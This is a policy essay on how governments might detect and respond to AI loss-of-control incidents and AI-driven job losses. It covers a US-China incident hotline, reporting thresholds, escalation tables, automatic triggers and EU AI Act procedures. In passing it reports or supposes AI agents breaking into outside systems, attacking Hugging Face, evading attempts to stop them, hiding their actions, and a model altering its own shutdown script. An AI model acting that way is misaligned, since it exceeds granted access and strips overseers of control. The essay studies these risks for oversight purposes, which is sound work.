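After a summit in Washington in September, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House had not given a starting date or specified which incidents would justify using the channel and what information the two sides would share.

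Progress since then has been limited. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

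The hardest detail to settle is which incidents should prompt a call between the US and China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

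Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese health portal and read only internal file names, much as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. Triolo's trigger would require a call, but Chan's wouldn't. Triolo's lower threshold is better for early warning, but a government that calls also reveals what its companies' agents can do and which of its rival's systems are weak. Triolo thought that whether the channel survived would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

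A government can't use a hotline to warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI itself took weeks to discover the Medicare breach, so even with a perfect hotline, neither government could have sent a warning before then.

The country that receives a call also has to believe it. Melanie Sisson, another Brookings researcher, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, but the receiving country can't easily tell which it is dealing with, and a spy agency could blame its own attack on an escaped AI agent. Sharing logs quickly would make an honest explanation more credible. So would a record of earlier calls about minor incidents, which is another reason to prefer a low threshold for calling.

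Public health shows how governments can define a reportable incident. Under the International Health Regulations, officials ask four questions about an outbreak, including whether it is unusual and whether it could spread across borders. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. A similar test for AI could ask whether an agent entered a foreign system, whether it is still active, whether it hid its actions and whether it could affect essential services. American and Chinese researchers already agree on some relevant signs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), to which both contributed, treats behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of losing it.

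### Why people don't act on warnings

Many disasters happened after someone had warned of the danger. Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, gives several examples in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). In the summer of 2001, before the September 11 attacks, American intelligence agencies had reports of an imminent plot and a memo about suspicious students at flight schools. Engineers warned that cold could damage the space shuttle Challenger's seals, and analysts predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm the Fukushima nuclear plant. Easterly argues that institutions discount such evidence because acting before a danger is certain seems costly or alarmist.

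Her examples all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often similar warnings come to nothing. An official who had acted on every alarming memo in 2001 would have spent much of the year investigating harmless people. The cases better support the claim that institutions need a way to examine weak signals together than the claim that they should have believed each one.

Sometimes no one is responsible for acting on a warning. In February 2026 an MP asked the British government what mechanisms coordinated its preparations for loss of control of AI. Narayan, replying for the government, described research, including a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work. He did not name a coordinating mechanism or an official to contact about a warning, though these may exist.

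Even when it is obvious who should receive a warning, it can be unclear who has the authority to act on it. The British institute might discover that a model can evade its developer's controls, but it has no power to stop the developer from using the model. Ministers could ask the company to wait, look for a power in an existing law or pass a new law. Narayan said that the government would legislate where there was evidence of serious gaps. If only an incident counts as evidence, the government will legislate too late to help with the first emergency.

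Acting on a warning uses up money and goodwill immediately, while the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. A company that pauses training may lose ground to its competitors. A labour minister who warns of job displacement may appear to be criticising the government's own plan for growth. If no disaster follows, critics can call the warning a mistake, and usually nobody can prove that it prevented one.

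Repeated false alarms give a busy official yet another reason to wait, so a monitor should publish how often its past alarms were right.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They called for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use those methods.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

A government can decide before an emergency who will act, how quickly and with what powers. In 2025 RAND called for this kind of planning for loss of control of AI, covering how to detect, escalate and contain an incident. The values below are illustrative.

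| Situation | Who decides | Time limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has entered one outside system and stopped | Duty officer | 24 hours | Warn the victim and get the developer's logs |
| The same model has done this repeatedly | Senior official for AI security | 72 hours | Suspend the tests or uses involved and warn other developers |
| Agents are still active and work around attempts to stop them | Minister, or a named deputy | 1 hour | Cut off their computing power, accounts and network access |

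Every entry in the last column needs a legal basis. If nobody has the legal power to order a cloud provider to disconnect a customer within an hour, the plan should record that gap rather than assume the provider will cooperate. Officials should also rehearse the plan, preferably on a weekend, because an attack can last for days, as the one by AI agents on Hugging Face did. A drill can reveal that a deputy doesn't know about their role, or that a hospital relies on the system officials are about to disconnect.

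Easterly proposes a standing council to combine weak signals. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet top intelligence and security officials every week to discuss incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what the government should do if it were true. A classified assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. She argues that this needs no new law or agency and points to a similar group at CISA, in which competing companies shared information about cyber threats.

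Making a single official accountable is the best part of the proposal, because someone is then responsible for every warning. The weekly search for the most dangerous explanation is riskier. It would produce 52 alarming explanations a year, nearly all of them wrong, and the official might soon stop reading them closely. It would help to ask the council for probabilities as well and score them later. Without a new law, companies could also decline to take part or withhold their worst news, and the official might need their consent to order more testing.

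For job losses, a government can pass a law that starts support automatically when an indicator reaches a set value. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a similar rule for recessions, under which the US government would send people money once the three-month average unemployment rate had risen half a percentage point above its low of the previous year.

Automatic support has an advantage over most responses to AI because it doesn't depend on knowing why people lost their jobs. Someone who lost a job because of high interest rates still needs an income. Automatic support can also start sooner. If 20,000 people lose their jobs and a parliament takes nine months to agree on help that a trigger would have started after one, they go without that help for a combined 160,000 additional months.

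### The case against automatic triggers

Sahm's indicator crossed its recession threshold in July 2024, but no recession began that year. Sahm had cautioned that a growing supply of workers might be raising unemployment without the usual collapse in demand. A government that had tied payments to the rule would have sent them anyway. The indicator had been tested against decades of data, whereas an indicator of AI displacement would have only a few years of data.

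Triggers can also switch off too early. In the United States, unemployed people can get extra weeks of benefits when their state's insured unemployment rate is at least 5% and at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. If the rate jumps to 6% and stays there, the extra weeks stop after two years because the rate is no longer rising, even though just as many people are out of work. To keep the extra weeks available during the slow recovery after 2008, Congress let states compare with a third year as well.

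The first published figure may be wrong. Suppose support starts when young workers' employment lags by 6 points, and the first figure is 6.1. If that is revised to 5.8 a few months later, the government has to either withdraw the support or ignore its own rule. People will also try to influence a figure that triggers spending, by lobbying over which occupations count as exposed or by delaying the publication of inconvenient data.

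A trigger that shuts down an AI system is more dangerous than one that pays people. Hospitals or payment systems might depend on the AI system, and an attacker who knew the rule could cause a shutdown. The next incident may also look nothing like the one the rule was designed for.

Elected politicians can also fairly object that it is their job to decide who gets public money and which companies must stop work, and that a formula written years earlier can't account for the other demands on a budget. Supporters can reply that parliament chose the formula and can repeal it.

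A good compromise is to require a decision after a warning without prescribing what it should be. When British inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter explaining why and what the bank will do. The rule doesn't prescribe an interest rate. An AI law could likewise require a named minister to respond to a warning within 30 days, in public unless security prevents it. Fully automatic responses make most sense where acting on a false alarm would do little harm, such as extending benefits by a few weeks or requesting a developer's logs.

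### Two warnings in the European Union

Suppose a member of the EU panel learns that a model on sale in Europe has altered its own shutdown script for several customers. The member drafts an alert, and the panel approves it on day 10. On day 20 the AI Office asks for more evidence, which arrives on day 27, so the office must decide by day 41. The Commission gives the developer two weeks to provide access, and the evaluators need another 30 days. By day 85, the Commission can ask the developer to fix the problem.

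The law sets only the AI Office's two weeks, and the other periods are guesses that could easily be longer. An apparent infringement of the Act would allow a faster interim order. But the procedure is designed for a model that poses a lasting risk, and it has no emergency version for agents that are already attacking a network. Cybersecurity teams would respond first to such an attack. Separate EU rules require many important organisations to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, but the victim may not know that an AI system is involved.

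Suppose employment among young people in exposed occupations falls far enough behind for long enough to justify a warning under the rule in the previous section. Eurostat and the national statistical offices would publish the underlying figures, but no EU law requires anyone to issue a warning based on them or respond to one. The AI Act helps little here because a qualified alert must concern a particular model.

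EU law is more specific about dismissals. A company that plans collective redundancies must tell the national authorities why, and the dismissals normally can't take effect for 30 days after that. If a company makes at least 200 people redundant within four months, the member state can apply to the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps pay for retraining and job searches. But if 50 companies each hire ten fewer graduates, 500 jobs disappear with no redundancies to trigger a notice or an application to the fund.

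| Stage | Loss of control | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the signal | Any panel member can start an alert | Statistical offices publish figures, but the law is silent on what counts as a warning |
| Getting evidence | A third of the panel can back a request for company records | Employers must explain collective redundancies, but the law is silent on hiring freezes |
| Issuing the warning | Majority of the panel | The law is silent |
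| Replying | AI Office within two weeks of a complete alert, with no stated duty to explain a closure | The law is silent |
| Deciding on measures | The Commission may act, but the law is silent on how soon | National governments decide, and can apply to the fund after large redundancies |

A member state could fill most of the last column itself. It could require its statistical office to apply a published warning rule every quarter, and its labour minister to reply to each warning within a month. It could also open its own retraining schemes to graduates who have never had a job.
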